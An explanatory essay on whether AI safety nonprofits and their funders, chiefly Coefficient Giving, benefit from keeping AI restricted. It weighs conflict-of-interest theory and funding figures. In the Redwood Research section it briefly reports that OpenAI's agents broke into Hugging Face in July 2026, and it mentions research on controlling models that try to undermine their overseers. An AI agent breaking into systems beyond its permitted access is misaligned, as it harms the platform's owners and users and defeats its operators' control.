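# Do AI safety organizations have a stake in keeping AI restricted?

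## What is the charge, and against whom is it made?

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, funders and research groups whose stated aim is to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them support restrictions, meaning laws, treaties or binding commitments that ban, cap or delay some kind of AI system. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI faster and under few restrictions, dispute the danger. They also argue that the people who warn of it get income, careers and status from public alarm and the rules it produces, so nobody should trust them to say when a rule has served its purpose.

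### The organizations and the restriction

The organizations do different jobs. Funders pay for much of the work. One is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Research groups study the risks and publish on them. One of these, the Center for AI Safety, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Evaluators, such as METR, test AI models or review a developer's safety practices from outside the company. Campaign groups try to influence voters and legislators. They include the Future of Life Institute, which runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the Institute as a think tank with more than 35 full-time staff. The Institute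 also publishes a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, so it can press for a restriction and grade the companies that the restriction would bind.

Legislators can repeal a restriction on AI for their own reasons, or it can expire on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned by then. If the restriction instead depends on a condition, someone has to formally find that the condition has been met. The charge against the safety organizations matters most for this finding, which is called a readiness certification.

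The best-known conditional proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The early signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. By mid-2026 its web page listed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

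A vote or a series of opinion polls could settle whether the public has bought in. In the institute's US survey, reported by Hardin, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The scientific condition is harder to apply, because the text does not specify which scientists count, how broad a consensus must be, or who announces that it exists. A determined minority could also keep agreement from being broad. Many of the scientists who know the most about AI risk work in safety organizations or on their grants, and an accelerationist can reasonably ask whether such a minority would ever agree. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says the proposal is not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures, but his reading depends on someone being able to say when the measures are adequate.

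### From Baptists and bootleggers to paid doomers

The charge uses terms from the economics of regulation. As a government economist in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules, many of which seemed to impose large costs for little benefit. He expected industry to welcome his objections, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he tried to explain why, using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition for the day. Regulators were content because a blanket closing rule is easy to administer.

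Yandle also concluded that a regulation produced by a hard-won political bargain is difficult to undo. He thought full-scale deregulation would be rare: "Not when the Baptists and the bootleggers vote together." But he listed shocks that can break the bargain, including new technology and new information about who really benefits.

Yandle defined the two roles more sharply sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The Baptists make the public argument and monitor enforcement. The bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics and are "simply in it for the money". They care more about a rule's details than its principle, so a bootlegger would back a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking. One of his examples is the logging limits that protected the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. They closed more than five million acres of federal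 forest, while the timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly earnings rose 81% from a year earlier.

The Baptists in this model get the law they wanted and no money. Yandle does describe bootleggers who dress as Baptists, such as corn growers who began citing global warming when Congress threatened their ethanol subsidy, but those are businesses borrowing a moral argument. His work comes closest to the present charge in the 1983 article, where he remarks that government lawyers and economists will tend to bring enforcement cases against an industry if doing so can raise their lifetime earnings.

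Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's model to AI in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) describes the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives of AI companies who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He then went further than Yandle, writing that a cynic would suspect some apparent Baptists of being bootleggers too, namely those whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay to attack AI. Later in the essay he made the charge in his own voice, writing of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers: "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

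This changes Yandle's model, in which the bootlegger profits from the rule itself because it sends him customers. Andreessen's salaried researcher is paid to give warnings, and would be paid, at least for a time, even if no rule followed. Andreessen does not address whether that pay depends on restrictions lasting. Some of his evidence was also weak. Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links meant to show people taking money to attack AI. It led to a report by researchers already on Stanford's staff, who had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern.

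Two other passages of the essay are stronger. In one, Andreessen concedes that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. In the other, he asks the believers what would falsify their hypothesis and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He meant this as an objection to restricting AI at all, but it applies equally to lifting a restriction, since people who cannot say what danger would look like will have trouble telling when it has passed.

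Others made the same accusation that year. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* distinguished company chiefs, who use talk of apocalypse to sell products, from people for whom the panic is itself "their product, their main career, and their source of income". It considered the second group worse and gave the institutes of effective altruism as its prime example. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has supplied much of the funding for AI safety.

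### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By late 2025 the charge had reached the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that American distrust of AI was not organic. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of nonprofits that effective-altruist billionaires had financed with about $1 billion. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. She calls them a top-down movement.

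Andreessen accused staff who earn a living as doomers. Sacks instead accused the donors, billionaires who he said were spending fortunes on propaganda. That is a charge of undue influence, which may be fair to raise about any small group of donors, but it does not show that the donors profit from restrictions.

As proof that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which could produce such a gap without donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a more specific objection to Roytburg: most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If donors had manufactured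 public opinion, one would expect the public to repeat their message. Open Philanthropy answered that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on both.

### The Coxon resignation

The largest dispute over this question so far came in September 2026 and concerned a man who did not work for a safety organization. Jacob Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because he believed the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani 2026, Associated Press). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

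According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and over twenty members of Congress called for action. Elon Musk called the affair a psy-op. These reactions appear in an essay by Ian Duncan, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026).

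The attacks that followed were mostly about Coxon's associations. Within two days, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become a lot more complicated. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to an organized ideological group before he joined the two companies, and that the group had orchestrated the publicity, though he allowed that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". On 24 September, Pirate Wires alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had been booking Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had denied working with any third party. One source also said that the firm had booked another prominent safety figure in advance for interviews that coincided with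 the announcement. The forum user SmokingJoe (2026) copied the Pirate Wires post to Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

If Pirate Wires is right, Coxon was not fully candid about the help he had, and the advance booking would suggest a plan. Neither would show whether he is right about AI. The financial version of the charge also fits him badly, because he gave up the money he could have had from Anthropic. He did gain attention and standing, so the critics wrote about those and about the people he associated with.

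Duncan's essay contains the most careful version of the complaint. According to Huxiu's summary, Duncan accepts that Coxon may well be sincere, but objects that AI evaluators and the people whose work they evaluate belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules requiring anyone to step aside. Duncan proposes compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside supervision, none of which assumes that anyone is lying.

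### Interest, bias and dishonesty

Medicine has had to think about conflicts of interest for longer, and its definition is useful here. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, described a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare. For whoever certifies AI, it would be a correct finding about safety. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count, though the institute's committee says it is not necessarily more corrupting than the others.

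On this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it has any effect. It is a feature of an organization's situation, and evidence of it can be found in the organization's accounts and contracts. Bias is a fault in judgement. People can be biased without noticing, and bias can be detected by comparing a series of judgements with what later happened. Dishonesty means saying what one does not believe, and showing it requires evidence of what people say in private. Andreessen conflates the three in his remark about paid doomers, because he starts from the fact that they draw a salary and ends by discounting the statements of everyone who does.

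The organizations are not exempt under this definition, either. People with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their decisions rather than their finances. The National Academies committee gives two objections that also apply to AI. First, most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Second, many decisions are close calls, and whether people accept them depends on whether the public trusts the person deciding. A finding that superintelligence is or is not yet ready would very likely be a close call.

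The charge therefore comes apart into three claims:

1. The organizations would lose money, jobs or standing if restrictions ended.
2. That prospect bends their judgement about whether AI is ready.
3. They should therefore not certify readiness.

The claims are less tightly linked than the critics' wording suggests. An organization could stand to lose a great deal and still judge well. The conclusion about certification does not require proof of bias, since conflict-of-interest rules exist so that nobody has to prove it. Proof of bias also would not settle who should certify. Somebody has to do it, the AI companies have a financial interest in the opposite answer, and a body that is unfit to decide may still be well placed to give evidence.

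### The reply from the mission

Safety organizations and their defenders usually answer that people join because they believe in the mission. There is a serious argument for this. The belief often came before the salary. Andreessen himself mentions people who claim to have studied the danger for decades, and for most of that time the field had little money. Someone with the skills to study advanced AI can usually get a job at a company that builds it, so a person motivated by income would have better options. Coxon already had such a job and left it. Most importantly, people who think AI may kill everyone think it may kill them and their children too. A salary matters little next to that, and they have every reason to want the problem solved and to know when it has been. If AI does bring the health and prosperity that the *Statement on Superintelligence* says it may, needless delay would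 hurt them as much as anyone.

This reply nearly refutes the accusation of dishonesty and considerably weakens the financial explanation, but it does much less to answer the claim of biased judgement. A group that recruits people because they think AI is very dangerous will contain few who are quick to conclude that it has become safe, even if none of them are paid. Conflict-of-interest rules would probably miss this problem, because they look for a secondary interest such as money, and a conviction about the danger is closely tied to the primary one. Andreessen's question about falsification is more useful here than his remark about pay. If believers say in advance which results would persuade them that a system is safe, everyone else can check whether they stick to those criteria.

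## Where does the money for AI safety work come from?

Whether safety organizations would lose money if restrictions ended depends on who funds them and what those donors own. A few donors supply most of the money, and the largest, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook. Until recently, the field relied heavily on him for money, but not on the AI industry. That is changing, because several of the field's donors invested early in Anthropic, and people who work there have promised to give away far more than the field has ever received.

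### Coefficient Giving and the Moskovitz fortune

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook money, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that rather than hire grant-making staff for the foundation, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell on a separate research project. That project became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Its staff investigate causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in his annual letter that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, so roughly four-fifths of the money came from the couple.

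Much of Coefficient's giving goes to causes unrelated to AI, chiefly global health and farm animal welfare. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a commitment from Coefficient to fund programs that save and improve lives at low cost. Coefficient's total giving is therefore far larger than its spending on AI.

The AI part is growing quickly, though. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that program reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These amounts cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (drawing more people into the work). The description doesn't mention AI policy, which Coefficient also works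 on, so its total spending on AI may be higher. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. If both forecasts hold, AI's share of its giving will have risen from about a third to about half in a single year.

Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its program head thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and wants safety groups to be large enough to use new donations if a wave of them comes. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Approval has also become quicker. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of one person besides the employee who investigated it, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute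 twelve days after the first conversation. Its staff also recruit founders for organizations they think should exist. Very few people therefore have a great deal of say over which safety organizations exist and how big they become.

### The other funders

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund has given about $150 million since 2019, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter series Inside the Black Box. The essay also reports that Longview Philanthropy, another grant-maker, has directed $198 million towards reducing AI risk.

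The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from one gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, made in 2021. The gift accounts for nearly all of the $665 million that critics attribute to the institute. The institute, which is behind the best-known call for a ban on superintelligence, therefore has less need than most organizations to please its current donors.

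OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is a newer and potentially much larger source. Berger told Smith that "AI resilience" is one of the foundation's big areas and that its interests overlap with Coefficient's. It has already hired away one of his senior colleagues, though to work on disease. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

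Governments have so far provided little of the nonprofits' funding. The US National Science Foundation's AI safety program totaled $10.9 million, roughly what Coefficient committed on an average day in August 2026. The agency ran it in partnership with Open Philanthropy. The United States, Britain and several other countries have their own AI safety institutes, but Berger says these have had trouble keeping staff. He expects some of the experts philanthropy pays today to end up working for regulators.

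*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient provides 30 to 40 percent of tracked AI safety funding, based on $336 million in grants since 2017. Coefficient reports committing more than $336 million in 2025 alone, so its present share is probably well above 40 percent. The essay also mistakenly gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011, which Smith puts at about $7 billion.

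### Why the totals differ

The critics' totals have risen steeply. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher David Sacks relied on, had traced a little over $1 billion by late 2025. In October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion, about $2.034 billion of it from Coefficient. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, then gave much higher figures. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post critical of the group, quotes the New York Post's account of the group's finding that a network of donors centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion.

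Part of the growth in Weiss-Blatt's totals came from changes in what she counted. A link collection called *Test Information Space* preserves a post in which she added the Future of Life Institute's $665 million to two earlier totals, raising them from $500 million and $883 million to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. One man's gift to the institute therefore made up more than half of the smaller revised total. The $665 million is also what the institute received, not what it spent. If the institute passes some of it on to a research group, and a later total also counts that group's grants, the same dollars are counted twice.

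Coefficient's October figure of $2.034 billion is hard to reach by counting only money that safety groups have already received. If the old estimate of $336 million roughly covers the years up to 2023, adding the $519 million committed in 2024 and 2025 brings the total to $855 million, which leaves nearly $1.2 billion unexplained. Policy grants might account for some of it, but the obvious source is 2026, when Coefficient expects to commit a little over $1 billion. If so, more than half of the total is less than a year old, and much of it has been promised but not yet paid. For example, Coefficient's latest award to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years. It is legitimate to count such an award in full in a total of commitments, but readers who mistake that total for past spending will greatly overestimate how much money the movement has had and for how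 long.

Transfers between related organizations can inflate such totals further. Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofit tax returns, lists Tuna as president of Good Ventures, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and two other Coefficient entities. When one of these pays another, the payment can appear on a tax return as a grant even though no safety organization has received any money. Anyone calculating a total from tax returns has to exclude these payments.

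Weiss-Blatt's total may also err in the other direction. Subtracting Coefficient's share leaves $845 million for everyone else. But the figures above for the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview add up to just over $1 billion, so she cannot have counted all three in full as separate money.

The Bull Moose Project's numbers are much less useful. Its $5.9 billion is twice Weiss-Blatt's total and nearly as much as Coefficient has ever given to all causes combined, so it almost certainly includes grants for global health and animal welfare. According to the Post, the group itself traced only about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the $5.9 billion, to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organizations.

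The $37.8 billion figure probably comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which gives the same figure as its estimate of what Anthropic's seven founders might give away if they keep a promise they made in January 2026. The essay calls its estimate a projection from reported shareholdings, and the founders have not named any recipients. Describing this as money pledged to "doomers" assumes that the heads of a leading AI company will spend most of their charity on warning people about AI.

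Coefficient's own figures are the best available for most purposes because they separate AI from other causes and give a year for each amount. But they too record commitments rather than payments, and nobody outside Coefficient has audited how it sorts its grants. Even so, they support Weiss-Blatt's main point that a handful of donors pay for most of the field.

### Redwood Research and the single large grant

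Redwood Research is a good example of what it is like to depend on such a funder, which a field-wide total shows little about. Redwood is a technical nonprofit known for research on "AI control", which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are trying to undermine the people in charge of them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate.

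*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The essay attributes the drop to donors who stopped giving, but allows that a grant cycle may have ended. The second explanation deserves more weight because American nonprofits commonly record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor commits to it, so revenue can fall sharply the next year even if no donor has withdrawn support. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. At that rate, it could have operated for about two more years without new money.

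Coefficient then gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith, about twelve times what Redwood had spent in 2024. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended giving it more than $70 million over the following two years. Redwood's size now depends on the judgement of this one funder, which had also supplied about $25 million of its earlier income. Berger told Smith that safety groups of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

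The Center for AI Safety, one of the larger and better-known groups, got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, while METR has looked for donors outside this circle. Small groups can depend almost entirely on one funder. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety researchers, asked Coefficient for $1 million and did not get it. In a postmortem quoted in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he describes the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had just been turned down, perhaps for good reasons, but an applicant in almost any other area of research would have had other funders to ask.

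### From Facebook shares to AI shares

Very little of the money that safety organizations have already spent is AI-derived wealth, meaning fortunes whose value depends largely on shares in AI companies. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, Tallinn's first fortune from Skype, and Buterin's from cryptocurrency. Good Ventures had total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, according to its tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. It had received contributions of $1.9 billion and $801 million in the previous two financial years, and in the last of those years it paid out $377 million for all causes.

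Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors and a non-voting observer at its board meetings. The New York Times looked at his position on the day the company went public, in an article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). His spokesman told the paper that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, so that they would not profit personally from selling it. He would not name the nonprofit. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates a transfer of $500 million worth of the stake to November 2025, which may only be when the news came out.

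Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), claims that the stock went to Good Ventures, that it grew from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about sixteen months, and that it now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. No public filing confirms any of this, because the latest one on ProPublica's page covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer.

His valuation is still plausible. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its last funding round before the listing (Ruwitch 2026), and $7.7 billion would be 0.8 percent of that, the low end of Longterm Wiki's range of 0.8 to 2.5 percent for Moskovitz's share. The claim about the portfolio is less certain. If Good Ventures received the stock and its other assets stayed near $7.9 billion, the Anthropic shares would have been slightly under half of the total at that valuation, and they could well be more than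 half after the listing. If the stock went to one of Tuna's other nonprofits instead, Good Ventures may own none of it, although the couple's charitable money as a whole would depend on Anthropic just as much.

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, an early funding round, in May 2021, and he too has been an observer on its board. Any stake he has kept from that round must now be worth many times what he paid. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was another major donor to AI safety, also invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its Anthropic shares sold for $884 million, which went to repaying its customers (figures from Fortune, 2025). The collapse also ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants, and some groups had to return money they had already received.

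That *Fortune* article is mainly about Holden Karnofsky, who connects the field's largest funder to Anthropic more closely than any shareholding does. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his new job has affected Coefficient's grants, but also found no mechanism to prevent it. The definition that the National Academies committee used doesn't require proof that he influenced anything. Coefficient pays organizations that judge Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who helped build Coefficient, has a spouse and an employer with a large stake in those judgements.

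### The money that has not arrived yet

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented the promise as a response to "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The company has also pledged 5 percent of its shares, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported. The shares are meant for a new Public Benefit Fund. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), from an automated news site, calculates that they would have been worth $48.25 billion at the valuation of $965 billion, and notes that Anthropic gave no date for the shareholder vote on the fund. Many ordinary employees also plan to donate. Before the listing, Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, because staff expected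 the shares to keep rising.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Existing shareholders, who might donate their proceeds, received only about $2 billion of a final total of nearly $120 billion, and the company kept almost all of the rest, according to Zinner's analysis of the prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The listing mattered to donors because it gave their shares a public price and a market in which they could eventually sell them.

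Anthropic's share price has moved a lot. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, and nine days later *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had slipped closer to $1 trillion. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price. A promise to give away a fixed percentage of such shares can gain or lose many billions of dollars in value in a fortnight, so any single figure for the founders' pledge, including the $37.8 billion, means very little.

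Berger's forecast of about $40 billion a year in new American giving has the same weakness. He gave it to Smith in late August, before the listing, using numbers from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who had estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded up and compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, rightly calls this a modelled projection, not a commitment. It depends on both listings, on share prices holding up, and on people giving much faster than the 5 percent or so a year that US law requires of private foundations.

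The $40 billion would also go to every kind of charity, and AI safety might get only a small share, but that would be enough to change the field. Five percent would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects much of the new money to pass through it. Berger says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has basically no idea how much will come, because the donors are individuals who haven't decided yet.

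## Would these organizations gain from a restriction that never ends?

The same law can help a safety research group and hurt the funder that supports it, though critics who say that safety organizations profit from restrictions usually treat them as one party with one interest. Either may also have different interests when legislators are considering a restriction than when someone has to decide whether to lift it. A group that depends on grants from a funder with large holdings in AI companies could easily lose money when the restriction begins and lose more when it ends.

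### Budgets, contracts and silence

The usual economic argument for the charge comes from William Niskanen's 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. Economists then commonly assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) explains that Niskanen instead assumed the head of a government bureau seeks the largest possible budget, which a sponsor such as a legislature pays as a lump sum for the bureau's output.

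Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, disagrees with the theory but describes its mechanism clearly. The bureau knows what its work costs, but the legislature knows only how much it values that work. The bureau therefore picks the largest program whose total cost is just below its total value to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. If every unit of work costs the same and each is worth a fixed amount less than the one before, the bureau's program will be almost exactly twice the best size, at which the last unit is worth exactly what it costs.

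A safety organization also knows more than most of its donors about how much work remains. If it behaved like Niskanen's bureau, it would overstate the remaining danger, dismiss smaller efforts as useless and resist any finding that the job was done.

The theory fits government agencies better than charities, because AI safety's main funders are closer to the work than legislators are. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work, and reported that they devise new projects as well as judge applications. Applicants will find it hard to deceive such people about costs, though both may hold the same mistaken beliefs about the danger. Economists have also questioned whether officials want big budgets. Miller and Moe point out that officials may prefer slack, meaning more resources than the work needs, and that Niskanen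 adopted a more complicated account of their motives in 1975. An organization that wanted slack could have it without the danger growing, as long as nobody declared the danger over.

Charities face a different pressure, the need to win the next grant. In *The NGO Scramble*, Cooley and Ron (2002) argued that this pressure can make well-meaning relief organizations behave opportunistically. One of their cases was a respected charity, identified by the pseudonym Refugee Help, that worked in the camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. More than 200 organizations had gone there to compete for over $1 billion in contracts. War relief contracts typically lasted three to six months. At the peak, overhead charged on the Goma contracts covered about 13 percent of Refugee Help's headquarters costs.

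Meanwhile, the forces responsible for the genocide were regrouping around the camps, recruiting refugees and selling some of the relief supplies. Many of Refugee Help's staff saw the problem, but the charity never held an internal debate or wrote a position paper about it. A former emergency manager told Cooley and Ron that nobody had stopped him from looking into such things, "but I was never asked to work on it either".

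Nobody at Refugee Help had to lie, which makes the case a more realistic warning for AI safety than Niskanen's scheming bureau. A safety group could go wrong in the same way by never commissioning a study that might show its subject had become less dangerous. But the theory does not imply that a group will always exaggerate danger. Refugee Help kept quiet about something that could have lost it contracts from the United Nations refugee agency. A safety group whose donor owns AI shares might likewise keep quiet about an AI company's failings.

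Cooley and Ron blame insecurity for this behaviour, and good safety groups are fairly secure at present. Coefficient's latest award to Epoch AI covers three years. Coefficient staff also wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they were short of grantmakers and had not received good applications for many important gaps. A capable group therefore doesn't have to compete with 200 rivals for funding. Funding conditions could change quickly if AI shares fell.

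### Nonprofits and believers

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, gave a more favourable account of nonprofits in 1980. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* calls his account the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. Like Niskanen, he considered buyers who cannot judge what they are paying for, a problem he called contract failure. A company can exploit such buyers by cutting quality and paying the savings to its owners. A nonprofit may not distribute its profits to the people who control it, so they have less reason to cheat.

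Donors to AI safety are buyers of this kind, because few of them can tell whether a risk assessment is right. Hansmann's rule also means that a safety nonprofit can't pay anyone a dividend when a restriction lasts another year. Weyerhaeuser's shareholders, by contrast, could profit directly from the logging limits that protected the spotted owl.

The rule, however, covers only profits. It doesn't restrict salaries, careers, reputations or AI shares that staff own privately. *Agents Without Principals* adds that a nonprofit with no shareholders to satisfy can become inefficient, or spend money on activities its patrons would refuse to support if they knew about them. The rule also doesn't help a donor choose between two safety groups that disagree, because it applies to both.

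CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) argues that Hansmann's theory is outdated because buyers now have much better information, such as university rankings. This objection applies less to AI safety, where donors have little comparable information about whose judgement has been good.

The reply that people join these organizations because they believe in the work also has an economic model behind it. In Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), a worker chooses an amount of effort *e*, which costs her *e*²/2 and is also the probability that a project succeeds. Success is worth *π* to her employer. It earns her a bonus *b* and, if she cares about the mission, satisfaction worth *θ*. She therefore chooses *e* = *b* + *θ*. If she has no good offer elsewhere, the employer does best by setting *b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2, or by paying no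 bonus if *θ* exceeds *π*.

If *π* is 0.6, to use an invented number, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and puts in effort of 0.3. A believer with a *θ* of 0.2, also invented, gets a bonus of 0.2 and puts in effort of 0.4. Believers work harder for a smaller bonus, so the money at stake in a restriction should predict their behavior poorly.

Much depends on what their staff believe in. Staff who joined to make AI safe should welcome a justified finding of readiness, because that is the success they were working for, but for those who joined to stop anyone from building superintelligence, lifting the restriction is a defeat regardless of the evidence. Besley and Ghatak show that an organization of believers may reject a change that would benefit its leadership, because the change would discourage the staff too much. They add that the argument applies equally to advocacy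 groups, which critics often accuse of rigidity. A donor who makes a gift conditional on a new mission faces the same problem, because the staff may work less hard for that mission.

The model assumes that employer and worker can both see whether the project has succeeded, because the bonus depends on it. It therefore doesn't apply to certifying that AI is ready, where people disagree about whether the work has succeeded and a sincere believer can get that wrong.

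### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how these interests combine. A funder holds $10 billion, 70 percent of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 percent a year. One safety group gets 2 percent of the grants. Legislators then impose a restriction that cuts the value of the AI shares by 60 percent, and the funder, now more worried about AI, raises the group's share of its grants to 3 percent. Later someone certifies that AI is ready, the restriction ends, and the AI shares recover fully. The funder concludes that most of the group's work is finished and cuts its share to 0.5 percent.

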